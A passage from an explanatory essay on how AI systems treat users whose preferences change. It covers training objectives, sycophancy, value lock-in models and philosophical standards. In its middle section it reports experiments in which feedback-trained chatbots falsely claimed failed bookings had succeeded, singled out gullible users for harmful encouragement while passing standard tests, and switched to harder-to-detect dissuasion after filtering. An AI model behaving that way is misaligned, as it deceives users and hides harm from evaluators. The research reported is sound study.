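Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers might use when preferences change. The last two columns of the table give the best policy for Bob and for Derek. Bob starts in his natural state, and the system will interact with him for at least three steps.

| Objective | What it rewards | How it fails | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Scores the person gives at each step, as she is then | Pays for turning her into someone who gives higher scores | Convert him | Leave him alone |
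| Final reward | Scores the person would give to every step at the end | Pays for winning her over by any means, even in a single step | Convert him | Push him into poetry |
| Initial reward | Scores by her preferences at the start | Can lock her in, or harm the person she becomes | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural-shifts reward | Scores by the preferences she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her develop better ones, and can still influence her | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
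| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time scores, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Leaves the system very little it may do | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | Her current score for the next step only | Can still pay for influence, and makes the system less capable | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | Scores by one set of preferences that someone considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and the system may still lead her away from it | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
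| ParetoUD | Policies that no version of her would rate below doing nothing | Often permits only inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Most current systems only loosely resemble one of these objectives, because their developers didn't have changing preferences in mind. Recommender systems trained over long periods count clicks as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. RLHF for chatbots is close to myopic reward, because training usually considers one answer at a time. But it also resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, and by then it may have flattered or misled them into agreeing.

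Training a chatbot without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot directly on people's comparisons of responses, also assumes that a reward or utility function describes their preferences well.

### Planning less far ahead, or further

If influencing Bob increases the system's reward only from the third step, developers could protect him by limiting the system to planning two steps ahead. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes longer to carry out than the system can plan. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues' example is clickbait, which people click on at once and which makes them trust the site less afterwards. A system that plans one step ahead serves clickbait, while one that plans further avoids it because it takes the loss of trust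 into account. YouTube tried longer planning partly for this reason, and Carroll and colleagues report that it reduced clickbait.

A feed that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also plan far enough ahead to build a habit in its users, which a system that optimizes one step at a time could do only by accident. Researchers don't know whether today's recommender systems have learned such strategies.

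A planning horizon that prevents one kind of influence can fail to prevent another. In one of the appendix's examples, doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points, then 8, then 7, and so on. Influence is best for a system that plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead. With 5 steps, the later gains don't make up for the early losses, and with 16, the rewards have fallen so far that doing nothing is better. A developer who saw a problem at ten steps could remove it by shortening or lengthening the horizon, but would need to know these numbers, which would differ for every other way of influencing the user. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is contrived, influence is best for every odd number of steps and for no even number.

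It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site chooses each video by predicting how long the user's whole session will last if she sees it. The system seems short-sighted because it chooses one video at a time. But the developers keep retraining the predictor on sessions that its own choices produced. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up making the choices a long-term planner would make. Real predictions are noisier, and users' tastes change in the meantime, so actual sites may never reach that point.

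### Why the safest objective often permits only inaction

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid choosing between versions of a person. "UD" stands for *unambiguously desirable*. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system. Among these policies, the system must use one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other would be better for one version without being worse for another. The system may influence the person's preferences if all the versions accept it.

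In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor either way. If Taylor became a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and if Taylor became a teacher, Taylor would prefer teaching. But the present Taylor and both future Taylors agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may persuade Taylor to take up either career.

Bob's case has no such agreement. Natural Bob gives 10 points to every step in which the system does nothing and −100 to any exposure, so he would veto any policy that exposed him even once, which is the right result for him. But Diana has the same scores, so the tired Diana vetoes every nudge, and the trainer has to leave her on the sofa permanently. In the table, only ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward protect both Bob and Derek, and they do so by leaving both alone.

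A cautious system could still be useful in a narrow role, such as managing a calendar, where all versions of a person would agree about most of what it does. The problem is worst for tutors, therapy chatbots and trainers, which people use because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action a system could take would be acceptable to all versions of its user, developers should ask whether to build it at all.

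Inaction can also be hard to define. Bob's system can stay silent, but a news feed has to put something at the top, and any choice will influence some readers. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions depend on a baseline that developers may struggle to specify.

### What happened when models trained on user feedback

Carroll and colleagues chose the scores in these examples themselves, so the examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that real systems fail often. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained actual language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see what they would learn. Other language models played the users. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, trained the chatbot towards answers rated thumbs-up and away from those rated thumbs-down,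 then repeated this with the new version.

The chatbot, a small open model that already had safety training, behaved well in nearly all conversations at first. Within a few rounds, it began to encourage users in harmful habits they hoped to hear defended, and to agree with political views, however extreme. When it failed to book a trip, it told users that the booking had gone through, because users who heard about the error tended to rate it badly.

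Many real people would not reward bad behaviour as these simulated users did, so the researchers repeated one experiment with only 2% gullible users. The chatbot learned to recognise the gullible users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while it behaved properly with the other 98%. Standard tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, showed nothing unusual in this model, and an average over all users hides harm to a few of them.

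Williams and colleagues also tried two safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety training into every round had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

The experiment only partly tests Russell's argument, because the chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses the simulated users already had instead of making them easier to satisfy. One setting came close to what Russell described, though the researchers concede that it was unrealistic. Users wondered whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users tried it. When the researchers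 trained over up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm didn't clearly increase, so whether planning further ahead makes influence worse in language models remains untested.

OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt something was off, but a small group of users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI released it. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update.

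In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Researchers have called for similar changes. *Position* (2026) argues that ratings of single sessions teach models to make a conversation feel good even at the expense of helping the user later, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes collecting preference data over much longer periods. These changes should reduce flattery that people come to regret. But Russell's warning also applies to long-term satisfaction, since the converted Bob and Alice with her fast food are both satisfied in the long term.

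Users of Anthropic's Claude also seem to reward behaviour they might regret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations that the researchers had flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower them. In a separate test with invented prompts, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. The flagged conversations were a small minority, and the researchers note that some people may sincerely want to hand over decisions.

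Companies still have reason to use such signals, since user ratings are free and plentiful. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models in a commercial product. Their reward combines a model of people's preferences with models, trained on real interactions, that predict how users will behave. The developers made the preference model the main part of the reward because the behaviour data was noisy.

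### How a weak bias grows in training

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that people only weakly prefer answers that agree with them. This is evidence against the simple explanation that chatbots learn to flatter because people like it. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used a language model to grade how strongly answers agreed with the user in three large collections of human choices. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a collection with raters from five countries. The difference was often largest when the user was right, and so agreeing was not a flaw.

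When Chatbot Arena users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the difference rose to 23.4 points, but the five-country raters slightly preferred answers that agreed less. The bias seems to depend on who the raters are and how researchers ask the question, so developers could reduce it by choosing their raters and examples more carefully.

Even a modest bias in the reward can have a large effect if developers optimise hard enough. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that when developers optimise only lightly, a model comes to agree more with users' false beliefs if agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average than correcting ones. If, for example, every agreeing answer earned half a point more than every correction, training would multiply the odds of agreement by exp(0.5 × *b*), where *b* is how hard the developers optimise.

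| Agreement with false beliefs before training | After mild training (*b* = 1) | After strong training (*b* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The raters' bias is the same throughout the table. A model that almost never agrees with a false belief has little agreement to amplify, which suggests that confident knowledge protects against this kind of training. But real rewards vary from answer to answer, and under strong optimisation a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can reverse the result. Shapira and colleagues found that such differences in reward were common in their experiments, and the model's behaviour drifted in every set-up they tried.

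Sycophancy mostly reinforces what people already think, so it is closer to lock-in than to Bob's conversion. Personalisation may increase sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before her question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. Such a profile records a user's views at the time the system compiled it. If she has since begun to doubt one of them, an assistant that agrees with the profile may make it harder for her to change her mind.

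### Whether an assistant needs a theory to help people who change

People help friends whose preferences change, though hardly any could say which version of the friend they are serving. Someone might encourage Derek to write for a year, notice that he is miserable, and suggest a walk and a different job. Carroll and colleagues raise this point and are cautiously optimistic because of it. An assistant may be able to make trade-offs that people find acceptable even if no objective is right in every case, just as countries hold elections although no voting system satisfies every reasonable requirement.

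This is a good reason not to treat the table of eight objectives as proof that useful assistants are impossible. Developers don't have to pick one objective and push it to its limit. But the comparison with friends leaves out how chatbots are trained. They are adjusted over many rounds towards whatever Derek and thousands of others approve of, while a friend would keep her own views even if Derek gave her a low rating. A salesman on commission is a closer parallel, and people are warier of his advice about what they will want next year.

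In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot gave sensible advice to nearly everyone before the researchers trained it on ratings, even though it had no theory of changing preferences. It had picked up something like ordinary decency from human writing and earlier safety training. A few rounds of training on ratings undid much of that with users who rewarded bad advice.

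## How personal assistants could hold back a society's values

An assistant that keeps serving its user's old preferences mainly affects that user. If most people relied on such assistants, a whole society might respond more slowly when its circumstances changed. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of how this could happen. The model uses no data from real users, so it shows what follows from their assumptions but not whether those assumptions are true.

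### A user, her assistant and a changing world

The model treats values as positions on scales. Imagine a scale that runs from −1, for people who think the state should look after the old, to 1, for people who think families should. As the population ages and public care runs short, people who accept some duty to their parents may cope better, so the position that suits circumstances best creeps upwards. A woman learns this from experience and moves towards that position. Her assistant keeps a running average of the views she has held, and talking to it pulls her back towards that average. In each step,

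change in *V* = *a*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = *l*(*V* − *M*).

*V* is her position, *M* is the assistant's estimate of it, and *E* is the position that best suits circumstances. She learns from circumstances at rate *w*, so a *w* of 0.05 means she closes 5% of the gap between *V* and *E* in each step. The assistant updates its estimate at rate *l* and pulls her towards that estimate with strength *a*. Tomašev and colleagues call *a* "alignment strength" because they assume that people trust an assistant more, and so let it influence them more, when it fits them closely.

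Suppose *E* moves by a constant amount *v* in each step. After a while, the woman and the assistant's estimate move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. The estimate can move by *v* only if it is *v*/*l* behind her, so the assistant pulls her back by *a* × *v*/*l* in each step. Her learning has to make up for that pull as well as keep pace with *E*, which requires a lag of

(*a* + *l*) / (*l* × *w*) × *v*.

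With the model's default values, *a* = 0.1, *l* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002, her lag is 0.08 with an assistant and *v*/*w*, or 0.04, without one. In general, the assistant multiplies her lag by 1 + *a*/*l*, so a strong influence does little harm if the assistant also updates quickly. The last column of the table shows how many steps it takes, under the same equations, to close half the gap after a single sudden change in circumstances.

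| Influence (*a*) | Updating speed (*l*) | Lag behind steady change | Steps to close half of a sudden gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 27 |

Tomašev and colleagues prove that any influence above zero increases the steady lag. This is less surprising given that the assistant in the model has information only about its user's past, so it can't tell her, for example, that the waiting list for a care home has doubled.

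A lag of 0.08 also does little harm by the model's own measure of how well people do. Someone with no assistant gets about 99.7% of what perfectly suited values would bring her, while someone who leaves nearly everything to her assistant gets about 98%, because the assistant acts on an estimate that is 0.10 behind. If circumstances changed in random directions instead of moving steadily in one, many of the changes would cancel out. The same equations then give a typical lag of under 0.01, which the assistant would raise by about a third instead of doubling.

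### Sudden shocks

Slow influence matters more when circumstances change abruptly. Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each had an assistant and also learned from their friends, with each person's values represented as positions on 60 scales. They then suddenly moved the best position by 0.8 and counted the steps until people were doing 90% as well as before. Recovery took longer when the assistants had more influence, and it became very slow when *a* was above about 0.25 and *l* below about 0.1.

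In a harsher test, Tomašev and colleagues moved the best position by 1.5 and compared weak influence (*a* = 0.1) with strong influence (*a* = 0.5). The weakly influenced people soon recovered, but the strongly influenced people were still far behind when the simulation ended 120 steps later. The researchers describe the strongly influenced group as trapped, but they also prove that in their model the effect of any shock eventually fades. With default values for everything else, the two equations leave 37% of the gap after 120 steps under strong influence and 6% under weak influence, and both gaps keep shrinking.

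So the model mostly describes delay. How much the delay matters depends on the length of a step, which the model doesn't specify. Eighty steps take less than three months if a step is a day, and almost seven years if it is a month. Lock-in becomes permanent only if the assistant never updates its estimate. With *l* = 0 and the other default values, the woman would move a third of the way to the new position and stay there.

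### When user and assistant agree

People in the model keep using an assistant that holds them back because they judge it only by how well it matches their values. The chance that someone uses her assistant is exp(−5 × gap²), where the gap is the distance between her values and the assistant's estimate of them. In the steady case that gap is *v*/*l*, or 0.02, however strongly the assistant influences her, so she uses it 99.8% of the time. Her values and the assistant's estimate can both be far behind circumstances and still match almost perfectly. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*.

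Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides disagreement. If the gap grew to 0.4, the woman would use her assistant 45% of the time without flattery, but 92% of the time if flattery removed nine-tenths of the gap's effect.

But in these equations the assistant's influence, the pull *a*, is the same whether she talks to it all day or never. Flattery therefore leads her to hand more tasks to an assistant with an outdated idea of her, but it doesn't move her values any further from circumstances. In reality, assistants presumably have less influence on people who use them less, so anyone who noticed the mismatch and cut back would recover faster than the model predicts. Flattery would then matter more, because it would stop people from noticing.

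### How individual delays add up

Friends are little help if they all have assistants too. Tomašev and colleagues prove that when everyone faces the same circumstances, the average person's path doesn't depend on how strongly friends influence one another. Social ties help only when people explore different positions or live in different circumstances.

The lag grows if people also learn about the world through their assistants. In one extension of the model, an assistant's estimate of the user influences how it presents some of the news. If half of what the woman learns about circumstances reaches her this way, her lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

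Another extension lets people's values affect circumstances. If voters are slow to accept that they will have to look after their parents, lawmakers may be slow to introduce paid care leave, and the delay gives people less reason to change. Suppose laws and institutions move towards people's average values at a rate of 0.05, the same rate at which people learn from circumstances. Without assistants, society then changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, and with assistants at the model's default settings, it changes at a third of that speed. Tomašev and colleagues call this *double stagnation*.

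### A loop through one shared system

Each assistant in this model serves one person, but in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider what happens when many people consult the same language model and its developers keep retraining it on what those people say. Suppose a hundred people have a hunch that a new food is unsafe. The language model learns the hunch from them and repeats it. Each person takes this for an independent opinion and becomes more confident, and the next version is trained on their more confident statements.

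In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI system estimate an unknown number from a stream of noisy evidence. Their success depends on the product of three things: the number of users, the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Everyone's estimate approaches the truth if the product is 1 or less, but the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if it is more than 1. With 100 users, that happens when both weights are just above 0.1.

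The threshold looks easy to cross, though a system with millions of users presumably gives each of them very little weight, and Qiu and colleagues note that people discount large groups too. The theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because a group counts as wrong even if it settles very slightly off the true number, and the theorem doesn't limit how far off the group may be. The users in the model never allow for the AI having learned from them. If they did, they would stop counting their own opinions twice.

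Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with opinions. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with views taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for the young. It also played a trusted authority that read everyone's views and announced a summary. Over the rounds, opinions on all four topics converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the average on one topic had started near the middle.

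This shows that the loop can produce agreement, but the simulated people were told to trust the authority and never saw new evidence. They may also have behaved more like language models than people. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports that repeated conversations between simulated people can distort a society's intended mix of values even when few individuals seem to change theirs.

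### What the chat records show

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They used language models to extract the concepts in each conversation and pick out those about morality, politics or religion. They then scored how varied these concepts were, from 0 if they were all identical to 1 if they were all unrelated.

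Variety fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo, so there was no general decline. The better evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches the researchers could examine. When they followed the heaviest users individually, variety fell after switches on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

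A new version can change what people write about for ordinary reasons, such as refusing more political requests. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The measure is also only loosely related to values. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about abortion may not have changed her view, and two people who both ask about it may disagree.

Other researchers have tested part of the loop without people. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models a trait such as superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on text from the one before. The trait usually stayed the same or faded, and it grew stronger in only 12 of the 270 runs that trained on documents. It did reliably grow when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own latest answers to the original model's. They present this as a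 simplified version of a company that keeps updating a chatbot whose users like its newest habits.

So a chatbot's tendency won't necessarily grow just because its text ends up in training data. But *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that developers can't protect people's independence by filtering AI text from training data, because people who have used AI may write and choose differently. It describes the full loop of influence, from people to AI and back, as unstudied.

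### Whether the best values follow circumstances

The DeepMind model assumes that circumstances determine which values are best, so it counts any delay as a loss. The historian Ian Morris offers some support for the idea that circumstances shape values. *Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli, 2016) summarises his theory that people tended to become more tolerant of hierarchy when farming replaced foraging, and less tolerant of it when they began to burn fossil fuels.

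But suppose an early farmer had owned an assistant that kept reminding him of his grandparents' belief that nobody should rule over others. By the model's measure, the assistant would have held him back. Many people today would say that he had better values than his neighbours, who had merely adapted. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their model can't distinguish good change from harmful change, and that attachment to the past might protect people when a society begins to erode human rights.

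The model also assumes that adults keep adjusting. But most views in the American panels seemed settled, and Vaisey and Kiley concluded that local events rarely changed them for good. If *w* is close to zero for most adults, their views will lag far behind circumstances with or without assistants, and societies will change mainly as young people replace old ones. The simulated population has no births or deaths, so it leaves out this kind of change. A young person would have no long past for an assistant to pull her back to, though it might pull her towards something else.

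### Whether assistants pull people towards their past

Most of the evidence that AI influences people is about shifts in other directions. In the experiments described earlier, biased autocomplete moved people towards the assistant's opinion, and X's algorithm moved some users to the right. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), a trial that measured value priorities directly, found that brief chats with chatbots from any of three companies shifted people towards personal over social concerns. The shift had largely gone by the next task.

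This fits another extension by Tomašev and colleagues somewhat better, in which the developer gives every assistant the same fixed values. The main danger there is that people become alike as the assistants pull everyone towards those values. A society could lose its variety this way even while changing quickly.

Assistants sometimes rely on outdated information about their users. In an example from *STALE* (2026), a test of chatbots' memory, a user who commutes by bicycle later asks how to recover from a leg injury. An assistant that remembers only the cycling may keep suggesting cycle routes.

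*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on six-month conversation histories of simulated users. One user likes to explore questions by discussion, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. Each test question had four wrong answers, one of which fitted the user's old preference. If mistakes had been spread evenly, that answer would have made up 25% of them, but it made up 29% on average and more than 25% for every model. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. So *l* may be fairly high when people announce that they have changed and low when the assistant has to infer it. People often don't announce a change, and may not have noticed it themselves.

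But an assistant can have an outdated picture of its user without influencing them. The cyclist with the injured leg will probably just tell the assistant that she can't ride. Tomašev and colleagues assume that everyone is equally susceptible and nobody pushes back, but real people argue, laugh at bad suggestions or ask a friend. In the British trial, the warmest chatbots put people off. If most people ignore an assistant's outdated suggestions, *a* is close to zero and the delay almost disappears, however slowly the assistant updates.

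### A trial that could test the model

Researchers can measure how fast a system updates without involving users. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues had automated accounts watch videos that real users with far-right tastes had watched, then switch to moderate ones. Far-right suggestions almost vanished from YouTube's sidebar within about 30 videos. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts with a long far-right history. Researchers could test an assistant's memory the same way, by having simulated users change their minds and counting the conversations until its advice changed.

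Measuring *a* and *w* requires people whose circumstances are about to change. In a separate study, Li and colleagues asked 160 such people to rate their preferences before and after events they had planned. For 17.5% of the 470 events that happened and had complete ratings, at least two of the six preferences that participants had linked to the event changed by three points or more on a seven-point scale.

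A trial could recruit people who expect to have a baby or move, and randomly assign them to four groups. One group would use no AI system, and another would use an assistant without memory. The other two would use assistants that remembered their preferences from before the event, one with a record updated every week and the other with a record that never changed. If a step is a week and the default values are right, people whose assistant has no memory should have made half of their eventual change fourteen weeks after the event, compared with about 36% for those with the weekly record and about 29% for those with the unchanged record. If all three groups with assistants change equally fast, assistants don't hold people back by remembering their preferences. If all three move in a direction that the group without AI doesn't, assistants do influence people, but not toward their past preferences.

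If only 17.5% of events change people's preferences much, the trial would need about 1,140 people in each group to include 200 who change. Researchers should also ask everyone again several months later, since some large shifts in ratings will reflect passing moods. Even then, they would have tested the model only on preferences such as food or daily routine. They would have to follow people for years to learn whether assistants slow changes in values.

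## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

A trial like this could measure how much an assistant speeds up or slows down a change in what someone wants, but not whether the change was good for her. That depends on which of her preferences we judge it by, or whether we should judge it by her preferences at all.

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several answers, which are easier to compare on a single case. Marta, a nurse, moves to a new city and subscribes to an AI companion to have someone to talk to after late shifts. She also makes three friends, who meet every Thursday. In January she would much rather spend those evenings with them than with the companion. By December she prefers the companion and usually stays at home, and she seems happy with this. One Thursday a friend texts to ask whether she is coming, and Marta tells the companion to write a polite excuse.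 It could write one, ask her why she doesn't want to go, or try to talk her into going.

### What she wants now

The simplest answer is that the companion should write the excuse, because Marta wants it to. She has tried both kinds of evening and knows what they are like. This answer doesn't require guessing what a wiser Marta would say, and people who override someone's wishes for that person's own good are often wrong.

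Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, shares this last worry, although he proposes looking beyond people's present wishes. He thinks people are too eager to interfere in their friends' lives and too bad at predicting what their friends would want. He also thinks a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say.

The main objection is that the companion helped produce the preference it now serves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system that optimises for someone's current preferences may shift or manipulate them. Suppose the companion sent Marta an affectionate message every Thursday at six, and by seven she wanted to stay in. Serving her present preferences would then mean helping her stay in, and that standard gives no reason to object to the messages.

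A defender can reply, much as Hayek did to Galbraith, that every preference comes from somewhere and that Marta's friends influenced her too. But we would still need to know whether some kinds of influence discredit a preference. Asking Marta in December won't tell us, because her answer may result from the influence.

### Contentment when there is little to choose from

Now suppose Marta injured her back in March. Her friends meet on the third floor of a building without a lift, so she missed several Thursdays and then stopped trying. She now says those evenings were always dull. She is as content as the Marta who could have gone, but her contentment looks like the sour grapes Elster described.

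The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised this problem in discussing poverty and oppression. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues summarise their argument, people's preferences adapt to what is available. A woman who has never had a chance to go to school may stop wanting to go, or may never have wanted to. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who similarly argue that unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and obedience.

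So Marta's contentment, like the failed pianist's, is weak evidence that her life is going well.

This argument could give officials or companies an excuse to ignore what poor or disabled people tell them. One way to avoid this is to treat deprivation as a reason to add options, not to overrule anyone. The companion could write Marta's excuse and mention that her friends might be willing to meet at her flat. If she enjoys those evenings, the stairs probably caused her change of mind. If she still prefers the companion, that is some reason to think her preference doesn't depend on the stairs, though people can go on not wanting something long after it becomes available.

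### What she would want on reflection

Yudkowsky begins his answer with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is box A and his *volition* is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Handing him box A wouldn't really help him.

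Marta's excuse might be such a case. Perhaps her friend's mother died on Tuesday, and the news is in a message that the companion has processed but Marta hasn't read. If the news would make her set off at once, the companion should tell her.

Most cases are less clear, and Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to her present self. The distance is short for the message about the funeral, since Marta would agree as soon as she read it. It would be medium if she came to regret her year at home only after weeks of argument and of talking to people who had given up their companions. It would be long if a far wiser Marta wanted something that today's Marta couldn't understand. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life we shouldn't act on a friend's behalf unless she would readily agree.

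His larger proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, is about humanity as a whole. A very powerful AI would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", as far as their wishes agree. Yudkowsky's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes it as a goal for an extremely advanced AI whose developers are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated targets. The proposal was never meant to let a commercial companion act on its own guess about what a wiser Marta would want.

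One of his suggestions does apply to her case. He thinks uncertain predictions about what we would want should count for more as reasons for a system to hold back than as reasons for it to act. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He says this is no good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. Similarly, if a wiser Marta might well care about her friends, the companion shouldn't pressure her to go out and see them, but it also shouldn't help her write a message ending the friendships without raising the matter first.

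Standards based on reflection work best when a person's preferences change because she learns something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore accept them as a partial solution, but think they don't help when her values change, because the later values aren't necessarily better informed than the earlier ones.

Reflection also may not lead everyone, or even one person, to a single conclusion. Imagine that Marta spends two months thinking about friendship, in one version through long conversations with the companion and in another while staying with her sister. She reads the same books and knows the same facts in both. In the first she concludes that being understood matters most, and in the second that being needed does. Neither conclusion rests on a factual mistake, so more facts won't settle which is right.

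If Marta chooses how she should reflect, she might choose badly, because her present opinions about that may be as confused as her opinions about Thursdays. Asking which method she would choose after reflecting is circular, because we would first need to know how she should reflect about that. Each of the two Martas would probably recommend the method that produced her. Yudkowsky wants our wishes extrapolated "as we wish that extrapolated", which is circular in the same way.

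When the endpoints disagree, he recommends caution. He calls unpredictability in someone's volition *spread* and contradictions within it *muddle*. When there is too much of either, he wants an early system to leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Marta's companion would therefore often take no position on whether she should go out. It would still have some guidance, since both versions of Marta would presumably object if it invented a migraine for her or hid her friends' invitations. Marta can also treat an imagined wiser self as an adviser whose advice she is free to reject.

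### A mix of past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, begins with his own long indecision about adopting a child. He thought becoming a parent might change what he valued, so he didn't know whether to decide by his current values or by the ones he would come to have. He proposes using both. He treats a person as like a university, which lasts for decades although its members change. The present self is in charge and makes decisions on behalf of the other selves.

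The present self relies on her own beliefs about what is likely to happen. To judge how good an outcome would be, though, she takes a weighted average of how much each of her selves values it:

*U* = α₁*U*₁ + α₂*U*₂ + … + αₙ*U*ₙ.

Each *U* is one self's score for the outcome, each α is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Here are invented scores for Marta, with weights of 0.2 for her past self, 0.5 for her present self and 0.3 for her future self.

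| Outcome | Marta last January | Marta now | The Marta who would result | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings with the companion | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6.0 |
| Thursdays with her friends | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6.8 |

Going by her present preferences alone, she should stay in, but on this mix of past, present and future preferences she should go out. The result depends heavily on the weights. If the past has a weight of 0, the present 0.8 and the future 0.2, staying in with the companion scores 7.0 and going out scores 5.8.

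Pettigrew proposes that the weight we give a past or future self should depend on how closely it is connected to our present self, through shared values, memories and beliefs, and through sacrifices that one makes and the other benefits from. In January, Marta made an effort to find friends in a strange city, so she may now owe something to her January self. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a short 2021 article for Open for Debate, Pettigrew says that we must give future selves some weight because our decisions affect them, but that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room". Marta can therefore use his theory to work out what to consider, but not always to decide what to do.

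People often argue, mistakenly, that they should do something because they will be glad they did it. Suppose the Marta who stays in would score evenings with friends at only 3, and the Marta who goes back to her friends would score the companion at 4. She will be glad whichever she chooses, so being glad is no reason to choose one over the other. When weighing her future selves, according to Pettigrew, she should compare how much each would value the life that self actually has, which is 7 for one and 9 for the other.

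Pettigrew argues that regret doesn't settle what a person should choose, because it depends on how she would rank the life she didn't choose. One of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, could write a novel that would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. For Pettigrew, her decision should reflect both the low score she would give the finished novel and the higher score she gives it now.

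The mix is harder to defend when someone else chooses. If the companion could make future Marta adore it, so that her score rose from 7 to 10, the average for evenings with the companion would rise to 6.9, just above the average for evenings with her friends. An AI system that maximised this average would therefore have a reason to change her. The average also requires her selves' scores to be comparable, and Carroll and colleagues doubted this in the case of the two Bobs. Pettigrew considers several ways to put such scores on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that dividing a life into moments ignores what makes it the life of one person.

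### Experiences that nobody can judge beforehand

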